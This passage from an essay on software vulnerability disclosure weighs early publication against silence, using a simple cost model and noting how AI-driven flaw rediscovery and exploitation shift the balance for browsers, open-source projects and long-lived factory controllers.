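People who favour early publication argue that flaws are hard to keep secret. Embargoes leak, AI models rediscover flaws, and attackers who watch public code for fixes are among the most likely to learn of a flaw early. A long embargo is therefore more likely to keep a flaw from defenders than from attackers. Users who know about a flaw can act without a patch, by disconnecting a server or watching it closely. Publication also pushes a slow software maker to fix the flaw and lets outsiders help.

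The argument for silence is that a flaw is much less dangerous when three attackers might know about it than when every attacker does. Almost half of the tracked PaperCut installations were still unpatched two days after the first fix, even though their owners had received a warning. Most users never read such warnings, and many who do can't act on them. On this view, the finder should keep quiet until users have installed the fix, which can be weeks after its release.

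A simple comparison shows when each side is right. Let m be the number of times more harm attackers would do each day once the flaw is public, if users did nothing. Let a be the share of that harm that users avoid because they have been warned. For the days before a fix is ready, publishing is better if

(1 − a) × m < 1

In the original deadline example, publication raised losses from 2 a day to 20, so m is 10 and publishing is better only if users avoid more than 90% of the harm. They will seldom manage that, so silence was the sensible default when rediscovery was rare. When rediscovery raises losses from a secret flaw to 10 a day, m falls to 2, and publishing is better if users can avoid more than half the harm. If AI also raises losses after publication to 50 a day, m is 5 and the required share rises to 80%. Whether to publish therefore depends on whether AI has helped attackers more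 with finding secret flaws or with using published ones. The attack figures for 2026 suggest it has helped more with using published ones, which favours silence for most flaws for now.

The case for publishing early is stronger than the case for waiting when attackers are already using the flaw, because m is then much closer to 1. Anthropic's 7-day limit for such flaws is consistent with this. Early publication also has the stronger case when many people already know about the flaw, or when a simple workaround can block attacks until the fix arrives.

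Staying silent about a flaw works best when a product has a single maker that can update every copy automatically, as with a browser or a phone. The maker can send out the fix within days and explain it afterwards. Open-source projects would struggle to do this, because anyone who reads the code can usually see their fixes. They may have to prepare the fix in private and release it everywhere at once, as PHP's developers tried to do.

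Neither approach suits a factory controller that its owner won't update for ten years. Waiting for everyone to patch could take a decade, and a public warning would help attackers more than it would help an owner who can't disconnect the machine. The finder can still warn the most important operators privately and help them put a barrier, such as a firewall, in front of the controller. The finder should assume that the warning will leak if enough operators receive it, and should prepare the public advice beforehand.
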